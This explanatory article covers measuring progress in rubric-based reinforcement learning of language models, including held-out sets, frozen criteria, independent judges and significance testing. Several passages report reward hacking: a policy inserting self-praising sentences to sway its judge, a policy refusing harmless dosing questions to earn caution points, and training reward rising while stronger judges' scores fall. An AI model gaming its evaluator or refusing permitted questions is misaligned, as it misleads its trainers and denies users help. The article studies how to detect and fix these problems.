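# Using a held-out set to judge whether rubric changes still improve a model in training

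## Why a changing rubric needs an outside measure

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks that have no single checkable answer, such as medical advice, essays or research summaries. In mathematics or programming, a short program can compare the model's answer with the right one, or run its code, and the result serves as the reward. Nobody can write such a program to judge how well an answer explains a drug's side effects. The trainer therefore writes a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. A second language model, the training judge, decides which criteria each answer meets.

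One step of training goes like this. The policy, as the field calls the model in training, receives a prompt and produces several different answers to it by random sampling. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts to one prompt form a group. The judge marks every rollout on every criterion, usually as met or not met, and a set of weights turns the marks into a single reward. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compute it as

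$$R_j = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_{jk}}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the judge's mark for rollout $j$ on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. A negative weight makes the criterion a penalty. The reward does not go straight into the update. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, the trainer first converts it into an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than the others in its group:

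$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Limits on the update keep the policy from changing too much in one step or moving too far from its starting point.

In an invented example, a policy answers questions about household medicines and is scored on a rubric of three criteria. Correct advice has a weight of 4, while staying under 200 words and giving a reason each have a weight of 3. The policy produces four rollouts, all under 200 words. The first is correct and gives a reason, the second and third are correct but give no reason, and the fourth is wrong and gives no reason. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.675 and a standard deviation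 of about 0.25, so their advantages are roughly +1.31, +0.10, +0.10 and −1.51.

Deleting the length criterion makes the rewards 1.0, 0.57, 0.57 and 0 and lowers their mean to 0.54, but the advantages stay the same. Every rollout had earned the same 3 points for length, so subtracting the mean had already removed those points, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in scale.

The length criterion in this example is saturated, meaning that every rollout in the group fully satisfies it. It raises the average reward but no longer separates the rollouts, so the policy learns nothing from it. The policy also learns nothing from a criterion that no rollout meets. The length criterion may still be worth keeping as a safeguard, because it will separate rollouts again if the policy starts giving long answers again.

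### Why trainers rewrite the rubric during a run

More rubric criteria become saturated as training improves the policy. *RARE* (2026), a study of evolving rubrics for open-ended writing, counts a criterion as saturated once all eight rollouts get full credit on it. The share of initial criteria that had saturated grew through the run, and grew faster towards the end. This share is cumulative, so it cannot fall, and it includes criteria on which later rollouts may have missed full credit. Even so, a rubric that separated good answers from bad ones at the start can end up with much of its weight on things the policy always does.

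Exploited criteria do more damage because they train the policy toward behavior nobody wanted. Rezaei and colleagues cite a pattern that earlier researchers named "self-praising". The policy learns to include sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge then tends to rate the advice as relevant. A rubric written before training cannot list every such trick.

A rubric can also leave out some failures and merits entirely. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a chemistry question on how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards its points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid and one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to the gas both get full marks, so the reward does not push the policy toward either.

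Several groups have automated the repair. OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, has a language model compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier one and turn the differences into new criteria. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) generate new criteria from each group of rollouts, drop those on which all rollouts score the same, and keep a fixed number whose scores vary most.

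If a trainer follows the last rule and always removes the criteria that the policy has mastered, while keeping those that some rollouts meet and others fail, the reward always measures the policy on what it does inconsistently. The reward can then stay flat or fall even while the policy keeps improving.

### Rewards under two rubrics do not compare

In the medicine example, suppose the trainer notices at step 100 that the length criterion is saturated and replaces it with a harder one of the same weight, which requires the answer to say when to call a doctor. Training then continues to step 150. The percentages below are the share of rollouts in a whole batch that meet each criterion.

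| | Step 100 | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice (weight 4) | 60% | 70% |
| Gives a reason (weight 3) | 50% | 60% |
| Under 200 words (weight 3, old rubric only) | 100% | 100% |
| Says when to call a doctor (weight 3, new rubric only) | 10% | 30% |
| Mean reward under the old rubric | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Mean reward under the new rubric | 0.42 | 0.55 |

The training log records the reward under whichever rubric was active at the time. The logged reward fell by 0.14, from 0.69 at step 100 to 0.55 at step 150. Yet the policy improved on three criteria and held steady on the fourth, and its reward rises when either rubric is applied at both steps. Switching rubrics lowered the reward by 0.27 and the policy's improvement then raised it by 0.13, but someone who sees only the log cannot separate the two effects.

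Changing the rubric doesn't disturb the training itself, because the advantage compares rollouts within one group and the judge scores the whole group under one rubric. But scores from different rubrics aren't comparable, so the score curve over time becomes unreliable, and most people check that curve first to see whether a run is going well.

A trainer could repair any single comparison by scoring the old checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) under the new rubric. But a run with hundreds of changes has hundreds of rubrics to choose from, and the trainer or the system wrote most of them in response to the policy's behavior at the time. A cleaner solution is to keep a held-out set of prompts that the policy never trains on and that play no part in revising the rubric, and to score the responses with criteria that stay fixed for the whole run. The policy's mean score on this set is the held-out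 score. Rezaei and colleagues did something close to this. They let the training rubric grow and evaluated the policy ten times in each pass through the data, using a fixed evaluation set that contained none of the newly elicited criteria.

### AMARIS: a rubric that changes at every step

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes further than most. The paper also explains in unusual detail why the system changed its rubric or left it alone. The name stands for A Memory-Augmented Rubric Improvement System. By default, the system uses one shared rubric for all prompts and revises it after every training step. The main experiments train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for up to 400 steps.

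A language model first analyses each rollout separately. It looks for signs of reward hacking (behaviour that collects reward without improving the answer), judges whether the performance is normal for a model of this size at this stage, describes how the current criteria may have led to the rollout's behaviour, and proposes what the policy should learn next. A stronger model then condenses these analyses into one summary of the batch, covering how healthy the training looks, which patterns recur, which criterion is weakest, and whether the task has become too easy.

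The system stores the analyses, the summaries and a record of each rubric change in a database that lasts for the whole run. Before each new change, it retrieves the four most recent summaries and runs up to ten searches for older material, for example on whether a similar fix had backfired. Wu and colleagues call this the memory, and the system made fewer edits that it soon reversed when it had this memory. A final model reads the summary and the retrieved history and chooses one of three modes.

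A defensive update fixes a criterion that the policy is exploiting. In one published case, a user asks whether to double the next dose of amoxicillin after missing one, and the policy refuses to advise. The rubric had been giving the refusal points for caution and for recommending a doctor. The update cuts the weight on both, adds a criterion that rewards standard guidance with warning signs, and adds a penalty for refusing harmless questions without offering a next step.

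A curriculum-advancing update raises the standard once the policy has mastered the current one. In the published example, the prompt asks for exactly three short bullet points on why public-key cryptography matters. The policy got the format right every time, with bullets such as "Secures messages online". The system cut the weight of the format criterion from 1.00 to 0.25, tightened the coverage criterion to rule out repetition, and added two criteria, each with a weight of 0.75, for naming concrete functions and for packing information into few words.

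This case is also a real example of rewards that can't be compared across rubrics. AMARIS adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets, without dividing by the maximum. The bland answer could earn all 3.25 points under the old rubric. Under the new one, the same answer earns 1.75 out of 4 if the judge agrees with the paper's criticism of it. Changes can also raise scores. In a chemistry case, the system cut the penalty for decorative emoji from 4 points to 2, so an answer with an emoji scored two points higher without being any better. Wu and colleagues instruct the updating model to keep the positive weights at or below 5 in total, but the chemistry rubric adds up to 6.5 before the change and 5.7 after it. A cap would not help much anyway, because two rubrics with the same maximum can differ greatly in difficulty.

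The rubric changes a lot over a whole run. In a sample of steps, the average number of active criteria about correctness fell from 5.95 in the first 80 steps to 3.85 in the last 80, while the average number that give bonuses for extras, such as examples or alternative perspectives, rose from 1.05 to 6.55. The reward at step 400 therefore measures something largely different from the reward at step 1.

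The third mode is maintenance. Wu and colleagues tell the updating model to choose it when the policy "is learning well, trends are positive, and no hacking is detected". They then tell it to make minor changes or none because, they say, drastic changes can destabilise the policy when training is going well.

### What AMARIS gave as reasons for holding still

Wu and colleagues went through 1,200 step summaries from three complete 400-step runs, in science, medicine and instruction following, and assigned each step one dominant mode. They classified 334 steps as defensive, 413 as curriculum-advancing and 453 as maintenance. Defensive steps make up just over half of the first 80 steps of the runs, while maintenance steps make up three quarters of the last 80. They then sorted the maintenance steps by main reason.

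| Main reason for maintenance | Steps | Share of the 453 | In the first 80 steps of the runs | In the last 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dominant bad behaviour | 181 | 39.96% | 8 | 88 |
| A recent change still under evaluation | 116 | 25.61% | 23 | 27 |
| Rubric already compact | 72 | 15.89% | 4 | 41 |
| Held-out proxy improving | 51 | 11.26% | 5 | 18 |
| Evidence mixed or too weak | 33 | 7.28% | 12 | 6 |

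Only the fourth row concerns a held-out set. Wu and colleagues describe it as covering steps where "a held-out validation indicates ongoing gains under the current rubrics". The held-out score is a proxy for quality, which nobody measures directly. Wu and colleagues treat an improving score as a reason to leave the rubric alone rather than keep editing it. This makes sense, because if the policy is still gaining under the current rubric, a change can add little and may do harm. There is no matching category for a held-out score that has gone flat; the reasons for defensive and curriculum-advancing steps are all behaviours to suppress or skills to demand.

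The fifth row describes a related case. In only 33 steps, the batch-level signals, which the system inferred from that step's rollouts, were too noisy or contradictory to justify a confident change. These steps make up nearly a quarter of the maintenance steps in the opening phase, but about 3% in the closing phase. The counts don't show whether the evidence became clearer or the summarising model just became more confident as its memory filled up.

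The stated intention in maintenance steps was to leave the rubric alone, but it still changed, which limits what these figures can support. Wu and colleagues counted 1,124 edits across the 453 maintenance steps, about 2.5 a step, compared with about 2.9 in defensive steps and 3.3 in curriculum-advancing ones. Most of the maintenance edits changed weights or wording, but 229 were deletions. The paper does not break the edits down by reason, so it does not show whether the 51 steps with an improving proxy had fewer edits than the rest.

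The source of the held-out proxy is also unclear. Wu and colleagues print the prompts for every stage of the system. The updating model receives the training goal, the model's size, the current and total number of steps, the active rubric, the batch summary and the retrieved memory, but no field is set aside for a held-out score. The closest is a free-text line headed "Other Context", and its example is a note on which training algorithm is in use. The README in the public code repository, *AMARIS* (GitHub account qualidea1217), lists the same inputs, including an optional line for other context, and doesn't mention a validation score or a held-out set. The science and medicine datasets have validation splits of more than 2,000 examples each, but Wu and colleagues never say they used them for the proxy, and they list only training examples for the instruction-following data.

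Neither the paper nor the README explains how the system computed the proxy or how the model that made the decision received it. Perhaps the experimenters typed validation scores into the free-text line. Or a language model may have written the phrase to describe a trend it inferred from training batches, without any held-out measurement. The difference matters because in the second case the proxy would be just another batch-level signal.

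Even with a sound proxy, the counts would still be a tally of labels. The AMARIS paper uses its own categories and assigns each step a single main reason, taken from text that the system itself produced. It does not compare AMARIS with and without a held-out score to see which version makes better decisions. Its benchmark tests are proper outside measures, but they use the final checkpoint, which is too late for a trainer deciding at step 210 whether to change the rubric.

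That trainer needs to know whether the model is still improving and whether the rubric changes are the cause. A held-out score is direct evidence of improvement, provided that the set is well made and the change in score is larger than its noise. It is much weaker evidence that the rubric changes are the cause, because a policy usually goes on improving for a while under almost any sensible rubric. In the medicine example, the score under the old rubric rose from 0.69 to 0.76 after the rubric change, but it might have reached 0.78 without the change.

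## Building the held-out measure

Before the first training step, a trainer who wants a held-out score has to decide which prompts to hold out, which criteria to freeze, which judge will apply them, how many responses to sample per prompt, how often to evaluate, and who may see the results. Each choice affects which changes in the policy the score can detect.

### Which prompts to hold out

The held-out prompts should resemble those the policy will receive in use, but they should not be near-copies of its training prompts. Near-copies are hard to avoid because datasets for open-ended tasks often contain many prompts made from one source.

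The policy in *RARE* writes video scripts on request. The researchers had one language model reconstruct a full script from each of 930 videos and another write five to seven different queries based on each script. This gave them 5,989 query–script pairs. They split the data by video, so all pairs from the same video went into the same set. The training set has 837 videos with 5,393 pairs, and the test set has 93 videos with 596 queries.

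If a random tenth of the pairs had gone into the test set, no query would have appeared in both sets, but practically every test query would have shared its story with a training query. For a test query from a video with five queries, the chance that the other four all landed in the test set too is about 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. During the run, the policy would have been rewarded for scripts on these same stories, under rubrics written for them. A higher test score could then mean that the policy writes better scripts in general, or only that it has learned what works for these particular stories.

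Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, measured how much such a leak can matter. Their agent translates database code from one system to another and keeps a memory of past work. They had checked by identifier that no training pair appeared in the held-out set, but some source snippets shared a reference answer, so 72% of the held-out items had the same reference as a training item. The memory seemed to raise the score by 0.015, but on the 103 items without a shared reference, the gain was 0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero. A simple program that copied the answer of the most similar training item scored 0.222, while the best language-model system scored 0.163. The agent learned through its memory, but the same copying test can be used with reinforcement learning. A trainer can answer each held-out prompt with the best training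 response to the most similar training prompt. If these copies score well, the two sets are too similar.

Variants of the same prompt also belong on the same side of the split. An initial analysis in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) put different versions of the same maths question on both sides, which made a statistical correction look better than it did with a clean split.

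*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends using a hash, a fixed number computed from a source's name, to assign each source to either the training set or the held-out set. New prompts from an old source then always join the same set, whereas a random shuffle can reassign every source when the dataset grows. A source with two names can still end up in both sets. For *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of old Polish texts, researchers split the data by document and then looked for five-word sequences that occurred in both sets. In 51 of 2,944 held-out documents, at least 90% of the sequences also occurred in training, mostly because libraries had catalogued the same newspaper issue or book twice. They moved every held-out document with an overlap of 50% or more back into training and repeated the check until it found no more.

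A held-out set can also share sources with the training set on purpose. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Wnuan*, trained a model to answer questions about one company's internal documents and tested it on 707 new questions about the same documents. Even after they removed exact duplicates, 458 of the 707 had a very similar question in training. The test suits a model whose users will ask about those documents, and they don't claim it shows how the model would handle other documents. But a medicine policy that must advise on unfamiliar drugs needs a split by drug.

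### Which criteria to freeze

The RARE researchers scored every policy on the same twelve metrics, whatever rubric had trained it.

| Category | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Query fulfilment | Covers the request; adds relevant detail; matches tone and style |
| Narrative coherence | Causes and timing make sense; characters act on their motives; details stay consistent between scenes |
| Cinematic executability | Viewers can see or hear the key information; a crew could film the shots; the pacing works |
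| Dramatic effectiveness | Engages and develops; pays off what it sets up; avoids formula |

The judge gives each metric 0, 1 or 2, so a script can earn up to 24 raw points, and the score is rescaled to 100:

$$S = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} e_\ell}{24}$$

where $e_\ell$ is the mark on metric $\ell$. A script with seven 2s, four 1s and one 0 has 18 raw points and scores 75. One raw point is worth about 4.2 on the final scale, which helps in reading the paper's main result. Its best method for evolving the rubric beat fixed rubrics by 3.82 points, or slightly less than one raw point per script.

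The metrics also left room for improvement, since the starting model scored 63.66 and the strongest model in the comparison scored 91.07. A trainer can make the same comparison before training starts. If the starting policy already does as well as a much stronger model, the measure won't show much progress.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, froze a different kind of criteria, which physicians had written separately for each prompt, about 15 per prompt. They took 1,704 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, and randomly assigned 1,204 to training and 500 to evaluation. A random split is safe only if the prompts are unrelated. They used rubrics written by a language model for training and the physicians' criteria for evaluation.

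Criteria written for one prompt can catch a missing warning about a particular drug, which a general metric such as coverage may not show clearly. But they are expensive because an expert has to write them for every prompt. General metrics work on any new prompt and make it easy to see which kind of quality is changing.

Freezing the starting rubric takes less work than either, but it is a poor substitute because the policy has trained on that rubric directly, many of its criteria will saturate, and it has the same gaps that made the trainer want to revise it. If a frozen criterion later proves faulty, the trainer should keep the original series of scores unchanged and start a second one by re-scoring the saved responses from every checkpoint.

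### Why one total is not enough

Shi and colleagues also published a breakdown that shows what a single total can hide. Their reward weighted accuracy at 0.6, semantic quality (the average of logic, professional expression and concision) at 0.3, and format (putting the answer inside the required tags) at 0.1. Over 327 updates, the reward on validation questions rose by 0.2380.

| Component | Weight | Update 0 | Update 327 | Change | Contribution to the total |
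|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.5836 | 0.7800 | +0.1964 | +0.1179 |
| Semantic quality | 0.3 | 0.7457 | 0.8840 | +0.1384 | +0.0415 |
| Format compliance | 0.1 | 0.2134 | 1.0000 | +0.7866 | +0.0787 |
| Total | | 0.5952 | 0.8332 | | +0.2380 |

Format had a tenth of the weight but produced a third of the gain, because the model mostly ignored the tags at first and always used them by the end. Accuracy had a weight of 0.6 but produced only half the gain. The format gain of about 0.08 could have hidden a 0.13 fall in accuracy, which would have lowered the total by about the same amount (0.13 × 0.6). Once format reaches 1.0, it can't add to the total any further, so the total will rise more slowly even if accuracy keeps improving at the same rate. A trainer who sees only the total might then decide that the rubric has stopped working.

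Each component therefore needs its own curve. Formatting is best left out of the total, as in RARE, which recorded it separately.

### Which judge to use

If the training judge also scores the held-out set, any of its mistakes that the policy has learned to exploit will raise the held-out score too. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports that training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. A reference judge is a stronger or independent model that checks answers but never supplies reward. It is not ground truth, but the policy has not trained against its mistakes.

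Held-out measures fall into four degrees of independence, depending on how much they share with training.

| What differs from training | What becomes a less likely explanation of a gain | What can still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The policy memorised training prompts | Flaws in the training rubric and judge; scores also stop being comparable when the rubric changes |
| Prompts and criteria | The policy learned only to satisfy the active rubric | Errors of the training judge |
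| Prompts, criteria and judge | The policy exploits errors peculiar to the training judge | Errors that both judges make; gaps in the frozen criteria |
| The whole measure: an external benchmark or human raters | The trainer's own criteria missed something important | Gaps in the benchmark; raters' habits and small samples |

Tkachenko and colleagues tracked their policies on new prompts, using the training judge to apply the physicians' criteria. At the end, they had two other models re-score the same saved responses. The policy trained on Rubricon's rubrics got 0.739 from the training judge, 0.675 from GPT-5 mini and 0.571 from Claude Sonnet 5. Its lead over a policy trained on a rival method's rubrics stayed about the same, at 0.032, 0.027 and 0.035. But switching from the training judge to Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its score by about five times that lead, so a trainer who switches judges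 halfway through a run will see a jump in scores that has nothing to do with the policy.

In RARE, Qwen3.7-Plus supplied the reward, while GPT-5.4 both graded the test and wrote the rubric revisions. If GPT-5.4 systematically overrates a certain kind of ending, that bias can enter the new rubric and then raise the test score. The reference judge should therefore be independent of both the training judge and the rubric reviser. RARE reduces this concern with outside checks. Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the evolving-rubric scripts in blind comparisons. Human raters did too, favouring them in 38 of 60 pairs and the fixed-rubric scripts in 13.

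An external benchmark can also reveal damage outside the task. During reinforcement learning, the Wnuan model's share of acceptable answers on the company questions rose from 80.06% to 91.51%. Its score on IFEval, a public test of instruction following, fell from 86.52 to 80.00, a loss that a held-out set of company questions would not have shown.

### How many responses, and how often

RARE sampled one script per test query. Tkachenko and colleagues sampled three responses for each of the 500 prompts, averaged the scores for each prompt, and then averaged across prompts.

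One response per prompt is enough to estimate a policy's mean score, but not its consistency. Suppose one policy always answers the same 60% of prompts correctly and always fails the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success on every prompt. Both average 0.6, but with three responses per prompt, the first policy's results always agree within a prompt, while the second's often differ. This matters for training because GRPO learns only from prompts on which rollouts score differently. Extra responses can reduce sampling error only so far, because they don't add new prompts.

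Each held-out evaluation costs money. Sampling three responses to each of 500 prompts produces 1,500 responses, about as many as Rubricon produces in three training steps. With about 15 criteria per response, each evaluation requires roughly 22,000 separate judgements.

The interval between evaluations determines how precisely a trainer can attribute a change in score to a change in rubric. In a system like AMARIS, which revises its rubric at every step, evaluating every ten steps measures only the combined effect of ten revisions. Shorter intervals separate the revisions better, but the policy also changes less between evaluations, so noise hides more of the difference. The trainer should fix the interval in advance, because running extra evaluations when a change looks promising will make the results look better than they are.

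### Who may see the results

Keeping a prompt out of the training data doesn't help much if the rubric reviser reads the policy's answers to it. Suppose the held-out set contains a question about a missed dose, and the reviser sees that the policy never explains what to do when the next dose is nearly due. The reviser adds a criterion for this, the policy learns the point from similar training prompts, and the held-out score rises. The policy has improved on missed doses, but the question no longer represents the many medicine questions that nobody has looked at, which is why it was in the set. After fifty such corrections, the score mostly reflects problems that the reviser found by reading the test. The same is true if a human trainer reads held-out answers and then edits the rubric.

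The reviser can find failures in the training rollouts instead. Fan and Yoon base their revisions on responses from training and use a separate held-out set only to decide whether to accept each one. *RubricWorld* (2026), a method for improving the rubrics of automatic graders, likewise uses predictions to choose candidate edits and held-out evidence to accept or reject them. In both, the held-out evidence measures how well the rubric agrees with reference grades, not whether a policy is improving. A trainer can still apply the principle by telling the reviser only whether the held-out score is rising, flat or falling.

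Even a one-word verdict reveals a little about the held-out set each time, and the trainer also uses the score to choose which checkpoint to keep. The chosen checkpoint's score is partly luck, so the trainer needs a final test set that has played no part in any choice. Shi and colleagues used 900 validation questions during development and kept 707 test questions until they had fixed the method and the checkpoint. Earlier, they had compared five mixtures of company and general training data. The five validation scores differed by at most 0.45 points, or four questions, and the mixture with the highest validation score had the lowest score on the final test. They had picked that mixture mainly for its results on public benchmarks. Gaps this small may be noise on both sets, but the validation ranking did not predict the final one.

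### A specification to copy

These settings are for the medicine policy. The shares and intervals are starting points, and a noisy score may call for a larger set.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Group by drug. Assign whole groups by hash: 80% training, 10% held-out, 10% final test. If a prompt outside training has a near-duplicate in training, move its whole group to training. Check the held-out and final test sets against each other too. |
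| Criteria | Write them before step 0 and never edit them during the run. Check that a stronger model clearly outscores the starting policy. |
| Judge | Use one model version, one prompt and one temperature throughout. Choose a model that neither supplies the reward nor revises the rubric. |
| Responses | Sample three per prompt with fixed settings, and save them all. |
| Schedule | Evaluate at step 0 and every 10 steps. |
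| Reporting | Plot the total and each component. Record formatting separately. |
| Access | Tell the reviser only "rising", "flat" or "falling". Show the trainer the averages. Let nobody who edits the rubric read held-out responses before the run ends. |
| Outside checks | Have a second judge re-score the saved responses from the first and last checkpoints. Ask people to compare at least 60 pairs of answers blind, and run a public benchmark for skills outside the task. |
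| Final test | Run it once, after choosing the checkpoint. |

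## How large a held-out difference must be

Suppose the medicine policy scores 0.70 on its held-out set at step 100 and 0.73 at step 150. The rise may be due to chance, because a second evaluation of the step-100 checkpoint would probably not give exactly 0.70. A trainer can estimate how much the score varies by chance. It is best to do this before the run starts, while there is still time to enlarge a held-out set that is too small to detect the gains that matter.

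### Where the variation comes from

Repeating the whole exercise could give a different result for four reasons. The held-out prompts are a sample, and another few hundred medicine questions might be easier. The policy samples its responses at random, so it may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. The judge may mark the same response differently on two occasions, or mark everything more strictly than another judge would. Finally, training with a different random seed, a number that sets the order of the training prompts and the random choices in sampling, would produce a different policy.

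*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much marks vary across prompts, responses and judges. Five models answered each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark marked from 1 to 10, ten times, and the same five models judged every answer. The figures below are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the model that AMARIS trains. Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), and the variances of independent sources add up.

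| Source | Variance | SD in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts differ in difficulty | 1.530 | 1.24 |
| Responses to one prompt differ | 0.266 | 0.52 |
| Judges differ in overall strictness | 0.947 | 0.97 |
| Remainder, including judge inconsistency | 1.486 | 1.22 |

Adding prompts or responses doesn't reduce the variation in judges' strictness, because a strict judge marks all of them strictly. If one judge marks every checkpoint, its strictness mostly cancels when the trainer subtracts one score from another, but only if it is equally strict with both checkpoints. Qwen, as judge, gave itself and Gemini 3 Flash 8.02 each, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 2.69 marks apart. Two checkpoints of one policy are far more alike than those two models, so uneven strictness should be a smaller problem for them, though it doesn't disappear.

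A judge's verdict on the same case can also change from run to run. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on MT-Bench gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. The judges in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which marked the work of AI agents, were much more consistent, with agreement across runs above 0.70 on nearly all metrics, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. They were most consistent on concrete matters such as whether the agent worked efficiently (0.934) and less consistent on the quality of its plan. Judge noise will therefore probably be lower on a held-out set with narrow, observable criteria than on one that relies on broad impressions.

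### The standard error of one score

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the value that an unlimited supply of prompts and responses would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population. For $n$ unrelated prompts with $k$ responses each, this gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_r^2/k}{n}}$$

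where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between prompts in the policy's true average score, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between scored responses to the same prompt, including the judge's inconsistency. More responses shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both.

The trainer can calculate the standard error without knowing the two variances, by averaging the $k$ scores for each prompt and dividing the SD of the $n$ averages by $\sqrt{n}$. Treating three responses to each of 500 prompts as 1,500 independent scores would make the result look too precise, because responses to the same prompt share its difficulty.

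Miller works through a case with right-or-wrong answers in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two responses per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Even an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

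A trainer mostly wants to know the difference between two checkpoints' scores, which can be estimated more precisely when both are scored on the same prompts. Suppose two checkpoints score 0.20 and 0.30 on a hard prompt, 0.50 and 0.58 on a middling one, and 0.90 and 0.96 on an easy one. The scores range from 0.20 to 0.96, but the gains range only from 0.06 to 0.10, because subtracting the scores prompt by prompt removes the effect of difficulty common to both checkpoints.

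If $d_i$ is the second checkpoint's average score on prompt $i$ minus the first's, the standard error of the mean difference is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\operatorname{SD}(d_1,\dots,d_n)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing and averaging can reduce the difference needed on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach significance at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so rubric scores may behave differently, but the reason for the gain also applies to them, because once pairing has removed most of the variation between prompts, most of what remains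 is random variation in the responses, which averaging can reduce.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to more than two models, which suits a trainer who compares several checkpoints at once.

### The smallest gain a test can reliably find

By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant at the two-sided 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain is exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance will push the measured gain below the line about half the time. To detect a gain 80% of the time, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

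$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE_{\text{paired}} \approx 2.8 \times SE_{\text{paired}}$$

Suppose a trainer has 81 held-out prompts, and the paired differences have an assumed SD of 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. The trainer should replace this SD with a measured one. The standard error is 0.20/√81, or about 0.022, and the minimum detectable difference is about 0.06. A measured gain of about 0.044 or more is significant.

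The medicine policy's rise of 0.03 would fall below that threshold. This would not show that the policy had stopped improving, because a true gain of 0.03 reaches significance only about 27% of the time with this set. When it does, the measured gain is at least 0.044, which overstates the true gain by nearly half or more. Detecting a gain of 0.03 with 80% probability would take about 350 prompts. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many prompts if nothing else changes.

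These formulas also assume that the mean of many scores follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer et al., 2025) argues that this assumption is unsafe for sets of this size. For a graded score averaged over many criteria, 81 prompts may well be enough. The assumption is least safe for a single criterion that the policy nearly always meets. If all 81 answers include an overdose warning, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a policy that omits the warning 3.6% of the time would still include it in all 81 answers about one time in twenty.

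Bowyer and colleagues found that the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores to imitate new samples, also performs poorly. They recommend Bayesian intervals or frequentist ones designed for small samples. Rankings from very small sets can be wrong. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) reports that the ranking from one evaluation changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

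### Prompts from the same source

The held-out set in *RARE* has 596 prompts. If the paired SD is 15 points out of 100, a set of that size gives a standard error of 0.61 points and a minimum detectable difference of 1.7 points. This calculation treats the prompts as unrelated, but they come from only 93 videos, about 6.4 prompts per video. A policy that has become better at one video's kind of story will probably do better on all the prompts from that video, so another prompt from the same video adds less information than a prompt from a new one.

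Miller gives a correction for such clusters. Within each cluster $c$, the trainer adds up how far each difference lies from the overall mean difference $\bar d$, then squares the sum:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Deviations within a video that have the same sign add up before the squaring, which increases the standard error. If the deviations are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the standard error stays about the same. For clusters of equal size $m$, the correction multiplies the standard error by roughly $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between differences from the same cluster. The effect on the example depends heavily on $\rho$, which the trainer has to estimate from the data.

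| Correlation within a video | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference | Equivalent number of unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 596 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 2.1 | 387 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 2.8 | 227 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 4.4 | 93 |

Correcting for prompts that share a source can greatly increase the standard error. When Miller calculated this correction for single scores, the standard error grew by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage. It grew by 88% on MGSM, where each maths problem appears in ten languages, and tripled on DROP, which asks about 16 questions per passage. Pairing removes the difficulty that prompts from one source share, so the correction for a difference may be smaller, but it still needs to be calculated.

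On these assumed figures, RARE's main gain of 3.82 points would be significant in every row, at about 2.5 standard errors in the worst, but its gain of 1.08 points from periodically revising a shared rubric would not be significant in any. RARE averaged each score over four training seeds, which also averages out response noise, so the true SD may be below 15 and the smaller gain may be better supported than it appears here. A short test of a single rubric revision in the same paper ended with a gap of 0.79 points, less than half the smallest difference that is reliably detectable in the best row.

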